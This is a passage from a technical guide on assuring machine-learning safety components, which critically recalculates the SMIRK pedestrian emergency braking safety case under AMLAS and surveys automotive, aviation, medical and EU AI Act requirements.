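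Rolling back to the old model works only if that model is still compatible with the car. If the camera or map has changed, the old model may never have run with the new one. The team should test the rollback before each release. If the old model no longer works with the current car, the team must plan to switch the function off instead.

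## A complete example: pedestrian emergency braking

The stop sign detector's requirements, data and test results come from several sources, and many of its numbers are invented. SMIRK, a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, has a complete public record. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it over two years and released the software, images, requirements, test results and safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that the evidence is sufficient. Their tables are detailed enough for an outsider to recalculate the results, and the recalculated results contradict part of that conclusion.

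SMIRK works only in a simulator, and RISE, the research institute that maintains it, rules out any use in real vehicles. SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. The radar reports an object, and the software calculates the time to a collision if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
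2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera picture.
3. If it finds one, a runtime monitor compares that part of the picture with the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large error leads to rejection.
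4. A few fixed rules reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If nothing has rejected the object, the car brakes with full force.

The car brakes only if every check passes, so each additional check can prevent needless braking but can also keep the car from braking for a real person.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Earlier sections used AMLAS for its three datasets. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers carry out its six stages alongside their ordinary work and return to earlier stages when a test reveals a problem.

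| Stage | Work | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the component must meet | The component has to deal with both hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into requirements for the model | Limits on misses and false detections |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the three datasets | Images of eight pedestrian figures |
| 4. Learning | Train a model and test it on the internal test data | A log of the training choices |
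| 5. Verification | Test it independently on data the developers have not used | A test by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | Test it inside the whole system | Simulated drives towards pedestrians |

The stages involve 34 documents, datasets and other items, and each stage ends with an argument that uses some of them as evidence. Paterson and colleagues draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram arguments. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support it, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom. Other boxes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. AMLAS supplies argument patterns with blanks for the details of a particular system.

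SMIRK's argument starts from the claim that the component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. Below is a shortened version of the part on testing and deployment:

- The model meets its requirements.
  - People who did not develop the model verified it.
  - The test results meet the limits.
  - The verification data are sufficient for the operational design domain.
  - The test platform is representative of the platform in use.
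- The requirements still hold once the model is in the car.
  - The tests of the whole system succeeded.
  - The system notices wrong inputs and outputs and responds acceptably.

A reviewer can dispute any line separately. But the written arguments for SMIRK mostly list the documents for each stage, so the reviewer has to work out why, for example, the verification data are sufficient.

The work was well organised. Engineers from Infotiv, who had no part in developing the model, led the verification. Reviewers from all the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification line by line. One inspection led to two new requirements, that the component must recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance.

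### From two hazards to numeric limits

The hazard analysis found two hazards. The first is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is that the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

One system requirement covers both. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision. The "only if" became a requirement to reject inputs unlike the training data. Six performance requirements follow, with labels shortened here:

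| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| PER1 | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% |
| PER2 | Miss at most 7% within 50 metres |
| PER3 | Make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres |
| PER4 | In 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once |
| PER5 | Place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position |
| PER6 | Process at least ten images per second |

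PER4 is the best of these because it limits consecutive misses. Under four robustness requirements, performance must also hold throughout the operational design domain and for any upright pose, size or appearance.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted much of the rest from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). They didn't derive the limits from a calculation like the one for missed stop signs, but they did check the four-second threshold against braking distances and confirm that the 93% was achievable. Neither check shows how many pedestrians a car that just meets the limits would hit.

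### Tracing the limits to the data

The team wrote 20 data requirements under the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues describe. Seven concern relevance, for example by specifying the camera position. Seven concern completeness, including walking speeds, viewing angles and distances from 10 to 100 metres. Three concern balance, and three concern the accuracy of the labels.

A traceability matrix connects the data requirements to the 12 requirements for the component. Each row is a component requirement, each column is a data requirement, and a cross means that the data requirement helps to meet the component requirement. An auditor can follow a hazard down to the images and back up:

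| Level | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirement | Identify pedestrians | Reject inputs unlike the training data |
| Numeric limit | PER2 | PER3 |
| A linked data requirement | Include all types of pedestrian in the operational design domain | Use only objects that may appear there |
| Data | Eight figures | Five geometric shapes |

The matrix has only 19 columns because it omits the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues specified this requirement mainly to match the earlier study and to anticipate assessors' questions. It is central to ghost braking, however, and it doesn't state how many examples of each kind are needed. Only 1.98% of the development images have no pedestrian, and 0.23% show a cylinder, the one shape used in development.

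All images come from scripts that move a figure or shape past a stationary car. Each figure goes through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points, and each shape goes through 20. The team then divided the figures and shapes among the three datasets:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
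| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Splitting by figure was a better choice than a random split, but it undermines the claims about completeness and balance. Borg and colleagues compare the age and sex of all eight figures with Swedish accident statistics and find a reasonable match. None of the three datasets has that mix on its own, and the development data contain no child and no construction worker. PER2's only cross in the matrix is for the requirement to include all types of pedestrian. The three datasets together meet that requirement, but the model learned from only three types.

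### The published results

The verification data contain 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. The team tested the detector alone and then with the monitor:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| PER1: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| PER2: at most 7% missed | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| PER3: at most 0.1% false detections per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| PER4: at most 1% of sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

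The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the PER5 limit. In whole-system tests, the component took at most 52 milliseconds per image, about half the PER6 limit.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the detector alone does not meet PER3, and give this as their reason for having a monitor. They conclude that the component with the monitor meets every requirement.

It doesn't meet PER4 as written, which allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. The observed rate is 2.3%, which passes only because the results tables apply a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets PER4 but breaks PER3, so neither version meets all the written limits. The 3% may be a mistake or a deliberate change that is missing from the written requirement.

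The 2.3% also shows that misses cluster within sequences. If the same number of misses were spread randomly over the images, only about 0.4% of the sequences would contain two or more.

The 96.1% for PER1 has a different problem. It is the number of correctly detected pedestrians divided by all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. On the images that show a pedestrian, the detector scores 99.86%, or 98.05% with the monitor. The published figure understates the detector's performance and would fall if the test included more images without pedestrians.

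### Close misses at the edge of the picture

The detector alone missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres. It also missed 165 in the slice for partly hidden pedestrians, where it found only 84% of the 1,031. These are very likely the same images, although equal totals don't prove it. The two groups also have 22 false detections each, and their totals are nearly equal in the internal test, with 172 misses at close range and 169 in the slice for partly hidden pedestrians.

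The "partly hidden" slice consists of pedestrians whose box touches the edge of the picture as they enter or leave the camera's view, because nothing in the simulated landscape can hide a person. The results therefore provide no evidence about people behind a parked car or a hedge.

If the two sets of misses are the same, the detector found every pedestrian in full view within 50 metres, in about 86,000 images. That is a very good result, but it also suggests that the images are easy. Borg and colleagues describe the weaker result at the edge as expected and record it in their log of known errors. The overall miss rate of 0.18% doesn't show this weakness because pedestrians at the edge make up only about 1% of the close images.

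### What the monitor does to the construction worker

With the monitor, misses within 50 metres rise from 165 to 2,927, and the miss rate at that distance rises from 0.19% to 3.4%. One table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres, but that is the total within 80 metres, and only 2,927 is consistent with the number of detected pedestrians.

All 2,762 additional misses are real pedestrians that the detector had found and the monitor rejected. All of them were within 50 metres of the car, and only 61 were at the edge of the picture. The rest were in full view, where the detector had apparently missed nobody. Most were images of one figure:

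| Figure | Images | Missed by the detector | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

The results look worst for the child, but in 4,035 of the 4,329 misses the child was more than 80 metres away, where no limit applies. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice and show that the component still meets the limits for that slice. Within 50 metres, the component misses about 0.9% of the images of the child.

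They make no such check for the construction worker. All three figures walked the same routes, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. The component missed the worker 2,600 times, nearly always within that range, which gives a miss rate there of about 9%, above the 7% limit in PER2. PER2 doesn't explicitly apply to each figure separately, but under one of the robustness requirements the component must identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance.

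The published tables label this slice "males" because the worker is the only man in the verification data, and the log of known errors has no entry for it. A reader could conclude that the monitor tends to reject men. But it rarely rejected the man in the internal test, so the more likely cause is the worker's appearance. The monitor had learned what pedestrians look like from three people in casual or business clothes.

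On the internal test data, the monitor wrongly rejected only 21 images of pedestrians. A random split would probably have hidden the problem, so it was worth keeping three pedestrian figures back for verification.

Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in all later images. This is safe if the object is a traffic cone, but if it is a pedestrian, one wrong rejection 45 metres away is enough to prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all. Only the driver can then brake, which is the first hazard again.

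Five of the eight figures were new to the monitor, and it had serious trouble with one of them. Even if the five were a random sample of people, the share of unfamiliar figures that cause this problem could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The 202,712 images of pedestrians do little to narrow that range because they show only three people.

### What counts as a false detection

The detector's overall rate of 0.21% false detections per image doesn't show how often it mistakes an object for a person, because nearly all the images come from scenarios with a pedestrian. Subtracting those scenarios' images and false detections from the totals leaves 1,000 images from the scenarios with cubes and pyramids. The detector made 456 false detections in them, a rate of 45.6% per image.

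The limit in PER3 therefore depends on the mix of test images. If half the images had come from the shape scenarios, the same detector would have scored about 23%. A limit per encounter with a non-pedestrian object would avoid this dependence and correspond more closely to ghost braking.

The monitor rejected all 456 false detections of shapes, but it also wrongly rejected about 1.4% of the pedestrians that the detector had found. Whether this is a good trade-off on a real road depends on how often the car meets pedestrians and how often it meets something else. PER1 to PER4 apply to the component as a whole, so there is no separate limit on how many pedestrians the monitor may reject.

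The monitor leaves 23 false detections within 80 metres, and Borg and colleagues argue convincingly that these would not cause ghost braking. The test counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box (the intersection over union) is at least 0.5. A box around only a third of a pedestrian therefore counts as a false detection, even though the car should still brake. In one example, the true box is much too large because a single pixel of the pedestrian shows below the visible arm, so the model's sensible box is counted as false.

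They found that newcomers to the project struggled with this and recommend training the whole team. They use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" only for the car. A specification should make the same distinction. Otherwise, a supplier and a car maker can agree on a limit for false positives but mean different things by it.

### Two collisions in 25 scenarios

To test the whole system, the team varied six settings: the pedestrian's appearance, starting side, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. A program chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, which were meant to cover every pair of settings. Another 13 scenarios used shapes. The team then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

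SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. The car hit the pedestrian in two of those scenarios. In one, the person started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed from 16 to 15.99.

Both collisions count as passes because the test only requires the car to start braking. This is defensible when a collision is unavoidable. But the second result needs an explanation, since the brakes cut the car's speed by nearly 8 metres per second in one scenario and by almost nothing in another with more distance. The published delay of zero doesn't rule out a late radar report, because the measurement starts only when the radar first reports less than four seconds to a collision.

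The 25 scenarios also cover less than Borg and colleagues state. Six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, too many for 25 scenarios to cover. Some combinations of settings may be impossible, but any figure could walk straight towards the car, and in these scenarios only the woman in business clothes does.

The second gap is in the car's speeds. In about half of the scenarios, the speed in the results is outside the range given in the scenario list. One scenario calls for a "fast" car, meaning at least 15 metres per second, but the car drove at 3.7. In 13 of the 25 scenarios, the car drove slower than 22 kilometres per hour, although the operational design domain extends to 70. The construction worker appears in four scenarios, none with a car faster than 47 kilometres per hour.

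Even with perfect coverage, 25 successes would be compatible with the system failing to brake in up to 11% of encounters, by the reasoning in the section on testing.

### What the developers learned

**Simulated data contain too few unplanned objects.** Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The detector had to see cylinders in training before it could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. Data from real roads would include bushes, signs and animals without anyone planning it. Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify negative examples for simulated data. A reasonable start would be to list the objects that could cause ghost braking and require several versions of each, because a detector's performance on pyramids is little evidence of how it will handle a deer.

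**The monitor works badly at close range.** Near the car, it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians, probably because most training images show people further away. The team compared several minimum distances and chose 10 metres. With a larger minimum, the monitor distinguished pedestrians from cylinders better, but it would have covered fewer objects. Because the monitor is switched off below 10 metres, the wrong rejections in the verification data must lie between 10 and 50 metres. The team might have chosen a different minimum if it had repeated the comparison with the construction worker.

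The monitor could detect nightfall or heavy fog when it was given the whole image, but a single shape changed the image too little to stand out. The team therefore tried three ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of its bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The final monitor does not process the rest of the scene, so a real car would need another check for fog and darkness.

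**Unrealistic radar simulation limits the system tests.** Every pedestrian, including the child, has the same simulated radar signature, and every shape has the signature of a sphere. Because the radar must detect an object before the camera software processes it, more realistic signatures might have changed the results, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge.

The industrial partners worried about liability and were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply responsibility. The project therefore had to remove most records of who contributed what, which Borg and colleagues admit weakens the work. A safety case for a real product can't omit these records, because somebody has to be responsible for each assumption.

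According to RISE, the published safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces. It assumes that the developers otherwise comply with ISO 26262, and it gives no assurance for external tools, including the libraries used to train the detector and the monitor.

### Repairing the safety case

The quickest repair would be to add the child and the construction worker to the development data and retrain both networks. The monitor would then probably stop rejecting the worker, but the team could no longer use either figure for verification. The team has already used five others in development or internal testing, so only the woman in business clothes would remain unseen. The repair therefore needs new figures, perhaps from another simulator.

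The requirements also need changes. PER2 should apply to each figure separately, with a limit per encounter as well as per image. The monitor needs its own limit on rejected pedestrians. The rule about permanent rejection should be tested with real pedestrians whom the monitor rejects once. Somebody also has to decide whether PER4 allows 1% or 3%.

SMIRK is still a good example despite these problems. Outsiders can find them only because the team published its requirements, counts and individual test scenarios. Readers could not have found any of the problems in a report that gave only "96.1% detected, all requirements met".

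### Later uses and criticism

Later work has mainly reused the images. *PCICF* (2025), a study of how driverless taxis deal with pedestrians, extends the dataset from one pedestrian to several. The result, MoreSMIRK, is a systematic dictionary of crossing situations that a program can use to classify what happens in traffic. SMIRK's safety case still applies only to a single pedestrian, which is one of its narrowest restrictions. Both datasets are available through AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, which notes that open driving systems such as OpenPilot and Baidu Apollo don't release their models and data for study.

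Silicon Republic names NHS Digital and the British Standards Institution among the early users of AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues report applications in health care, road vehicles and aerospace. The University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* still presents the method in the same six stages. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete application by people who had not created the method. They found that it worked well with ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Most of these reports come from the method's creators and users, and none of them compares the safety of components built with and without it.

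*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a review, states that safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. This is true of SMIRK, whose developers gave fairness high priority and interpretability medium priority but set no limit for either in the component's requirements. A limit on the difference in miss rates between pedestrian figures would have made fairness a performance requirement, which SMIRK would have failed because of its miss rate for the construction worker.

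AMLAS also covers less than its name suggests, since Paterson and colleagues place large language models outside their main concern. It specifies which evidence a team must produce, but the team must still choose the limits and judge whether the evidence is strong enough. SMIRK has an item for each of the 34 entries on the AMLAS list, but its log of known errors omits the construction worker.

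## Meeting the standards and laws that apply

No standard or law required the SMIRK team to set its limit for missed pedestrians at 7%. Most projects are equally free to choose their own limits, because most documents on machine learning in safety-relevant products are voluntary, and the few binding ones set hardly any numerical requirements for a trained model.

A law binds everybody it covers. A standard binds only when a law, an authority or a contract refers to it. Car makers commonly write ISO 26262 into their suppliers' contracts, for example, and the suppliers then have to comply although no statute requires it. ISO and IEC also publish documents of different weight, whose numbers look confusingly similar:

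- **International Standard** (ISO 26262, ISO 21448). National standards bodies have approved it in a formal vote.
- **Publicly Available Specification** (ISO/PAS 8800). It can contain requirements but needs less agreement, and it expires after six years at most unless ISO converts it into something else.
- **Technical Specification** (ISO/IEC TS 22440). It can contain requirements on a subject that is still developing.
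- **Technical Report** (ISO/IEC TR 5469). It only informs, so a contract that demands "compliance with TR 5469" demands nothing.

### Three documents for one car

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning random hardware faults and mistakes in design. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which is ISO/PAS 8800 itself, the specification tailors or extends both standards for the AI parts of a vehicle. For the stop sign detector, the division looks like this:

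| What goes wrong | Where to look |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the model's parameters in a car | ISO 26262 |
| Nothing is broken, but the camera can't see the sign in fog | ISO 21448 |
| The model misses signs at night because its training data had none | ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 21448 |

Some components need only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies these two standards to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and notes that systems with complex sensors, such as cameras, also need ISO 21448. ISO gives a similar example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

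ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover the hazard analysis. The vehicle's engineers do that under the two older standards or, for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, which appeared in 2025 according to the reference list of *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the car maker's safety requirements, so a supplier that claims to comply but has received none has skipped a step. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) follows the intended order. It takes requirements from an ISO 21448 analysis and derives from them the AI safety requirements for a module that detects whether an automated car is inside its operational design domain.

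Several of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins reproduces are specific enough for an assessor to check. Each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. Each test case needs pass and fail criteria. If the component meets its requirements only in part of its input space, for instance in thin fog, the developers must report this to the vehicle's engineers.

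Developers have to derive test cases with an appropriate mix of methods from ISO 26262, including equivalence classes and boundary values, but this requirement is questionable for trained models. An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the program should treat alike, so testers try only one or two from each group. Trained models often don't treat similar inputs alike, so one passed test per class is almost no evidence about the rest of the class. Equivalence classes are still useful for choosing slices if testers include as many signs in each slice as the limit requires.

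The specification concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO's catalogue entry, it doesn't cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as a language model that writes the data-loading script.

### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a project to define a lifecycle for its datasets, from gathering to maintenance. The reference version has these steps, here with questions for the stop sign detector:

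| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Which faults in the data could make the car miss a sign, or hide from the testers that it does? |
| Requirements | Which signs, conditions and label tolerances would prevent those faults? |
| Design | Which roads, cameras and seasons will supply them, and how will the team split them? |
| Implementation | Who records and labels, and with which version of the instructions? |
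| Verification | Does the finished dataset meet its written requirements? |
| Validation | Is it suitable for the detector's actual purpose? |
| Maintenance | What should the team add after a miss on the road, and what is out of date? |

Verification and validation can easily give different results. Hawkins's German pictures passed verification against the requirement for UK signs, but they would fail a serious validation because they lack the signs found only in Britain.

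The safety analysis will be new to most projects. Teams usually write data requirements from a checklist of good properties, as Hawkins's example does. It lists evidence of the dataset's safety analysis among the work products, but bases its five data requirements directly on relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. An analysis that started with the ways data can hide a missed sign would probably have revealed the problem of thirty near-identical pictures per sign, which none of the five requirements addresses.

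Traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements is also compulsory. SMIRK's matrix would satisfy this, but the model was trained on only three pedestrian figures, so traceability alone guarantees little.

### Successors under way

ISO lists the 2024 edition as published and due for revision. A series of full International Standards will replace it. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects on 7 October 2026, the very beginning of a process that commonly takes up to three years.

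A search for "8800-2" may also return ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, an earlier plan for a second specification with nearly the same name. ISO abandoned that plan in March 2026.

DIN, the German standards body, lists two technical reports that began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second may eventually help with choosing measures, but as a report it can't set limits. A new edition of ISO 26262 is also in preparation, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was a working draft in March 2026. For a contract signed now, the editions to cite are ISO 26262:2018, ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, along with a clause on who pays if the parties later move to a newer edition.

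### Functional safety in other industries

Most industries outside road transport base functional safety on IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. These standards predate machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that the mature ones don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report distinguishes three ways in which AI and a safety function can meet:

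1. **AI carries out the safety function.** The stop sign detector does this when the car relies on it to brake.
2. **A safety function without AI keeps AI-controlled equipment safe.** A neural network may steer a robot arm while a light curtain cuts the power if somebody reaches in.
3. **AI helps to develop the safety function.** A language model might write test scripts for it.

The second arrangement is worth trying first because the safety case can then rest mainly on the light curtain, which engineers know how to assess. The network's miss rate then affects productivity more than injuries. This arrangement isn't always possible. For example, no simple device can show that there is a stop sign ahead, though a map comes close.

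The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, which includes models small and well understood enough for engineers to check like other software. Existing standards are not sufficient for Class II, but the team can choose suitable properties and find methods to show that the system has them. No adequate methods are known for Class III. The report leaves the properties to be chosen for each application. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in operation gradually moves away from the behaviour that testers examined. The stop sign specification forbids such learning, which is consistent with this warning.

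The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this advice into something a project can comply with. ISO/IEC says part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standard, and part 2 will contain guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The series' third use of AI is slightly wider than the report's because it includes AI that helps to verify safety functions, for instance by proposing labels for a test set.

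A draft can change, so a contract shouldn't require conformity with one. A team can still use the draft of part 1 as a list of questions it may have to answer later.

### Aviation and the implemented model

An aircraft needs approval before it flies, so the authority's view matters more than any document's legal status. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not fully autonomous aircraft. Because the proposal is not binding, an applicant has to agree with the agency at the start of the project which requirements will apply, and should get that agreement in writing.

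EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States jointly developed the matching industry standard, so it has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. It covers models that stay fixed in operation. Like other aviation standards, it becomes compulsory only once an authority accepts it as a way to comply and an applicant chooses to use it.

Its most useful idea for other industries is to separate the trained model from the implemented one. One team prepares the data, trains and tests the model, and writes a description precise enough for others to rebuild it. A second team implements that description in software or hardware, following the ordinary aviation standards, such as DO-178C for software. The second team must show that the result replicates the trained model, either exactly or within a tolerance set beforehand. EASA's guidance makes the same separation and uses the term "inference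 model" for the implemented version.

This deals with the conversion problem. An exact criterion would reject any 8-bit version whose answers change, even if its accuracy hardly changes. An approximate criterion could let more mistakes through, particularly if the tolerance applies to raw scores instead of answers. For the taxiway sign system, a better tolerance would limit how many confirmed signs the implemented model may lose in each slice.

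### Medicine and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for each significant change to a medical device, which is impractical for software that its maker retrains every few months. The FDA can therefore approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI two years later. Although the guidance isn't binding, an approved plan is part of the device's authorisation, so a maker that departs from it may need a new application.

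A plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes, the second sets out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. For a program that finds tumours in scans, one entry might read like this (the numbers are invented):

- **Change:** extend the program to scanners from a second manufacturer.
- **Data:** at least 400 scans with confirmed tumours from those scanners, taken at four hospitals that supplied no training data.
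- **Test:** miss at most 5% of tumours on the new scanners, and no more than the old version on the existing ones.
- **If it fails:** keep the old version and tell the hospitals that it doesn't support the new scanners.

A plan that only promised to "retrain periodically to maintain performance" would give a reviewer nothing specific to approve. The scheme also works only for changes the maker can foresee. A maker can plan for a new scanner, but updating the model for a new disease that looks like a tumour on a scan will probably require a new application.

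ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. It doesn't cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level.

### How the AI Act reaches a component

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the requirements that matter here apply only to high-risk systems. A safety component of a product is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Software that is itself such a product, as many diagnostic programs are, is also high-risk.

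The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component because, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old one risked covering too many systems. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

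A provider cannot exempt a risky component by calling it a convenience, because the amended text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A model that predicts which floor a lift will be called to next affects only efficiency. If the same model can also open the doors between floors, it is a safety component.

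Whether Articles 10 and 15 then apply depends on which part of Annex I lists the product law:

| Where the component is used | Do Articles 10 and 15 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery, in Section B of Annex I | No | Depends on later rules for each sector |

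Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not apply to the stop sign detector, even in a car sold in the EU, though they may apply to a model that controls the traffic lights at the same junction. For aircraft, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, which is weaker than applying them. Machinery used to be in Section A, but the Commission now has to add AI requirements to the machinery law instead. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should now be able to avoid assessing a safety component twice, once under the AI Act and again as part of the machine.

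Summaries of these dates can contain errors. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* includes machinery and aviation equipment among the products with the 2028 date, but later reports that the amendment removed machinery from the list. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* correctly ties that date to Section A.

The list of duties isn't final, even for medical devices. Where medical law already protects people equally well, the Commission may limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify them. That leaves developers a year before the rules apply.

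### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. The Act uses "validation data" as data scientists do, to mean data for tuning. Its "testing data" are for an independent evaluation before sale, so they correspond to the verification data in AMLAS. Providers must document where the data came from, how they were prepared and labelled, what assumptions were made, and which gaps and biases were found. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting of use.

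As in the stop sign example, no one can test "sufficiently representative" until a project writes down a reference and a tolerance. "Free of errors" can't be taken literally, because checks of ImageNet's validation labels have found roughly 6% to 12% of them wrong. A sensible file would state the permitted share of wrong labels, the size of the audit and the result.

Checking for bias may require information that data protection law tightly restricts. A developer who wants to know whether a skin cancer program misses more tumours on dark skin may need to know patients' ethnic origin. The amended Act allows developers to use such data in exceptional cases, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, access is strictly controlled and the developer deletes the data afterwards.

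Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for instance through backups, and resist both inputs designed to fool it and tampering with its training data. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must prevent the system's outputs from distorting later training.

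The declaration may prove to be the most useful of these duties, but that depends on which measures the maker reports. The maker of a sepsis model could formally comply by declaring a ranking score of 0.80, but a hospital would still not know how many patients the model misses at the alert threshold the hospital uses. Buyers should ask for counts by site and threshold.

The Act has few provisions specifically on training infrastructure, but it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools or components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, which gives a buyer more leverage with a supplier that is reluctant to share information. Suppliers who publish free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models, so a team that downloads a free vision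 model may have no supplier to ask for this information.

The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, and this exemption resembles the American change control plan. Cars have separate rules. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to determine whether a software update affects the vehicle's approval before they release it.

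### The missing harmonised standards

European law often states a goal and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but once the EU has published their references in its Official Journal, a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, the provider has to show directly that it meets legal requirements worded in general terms like "appropriate".

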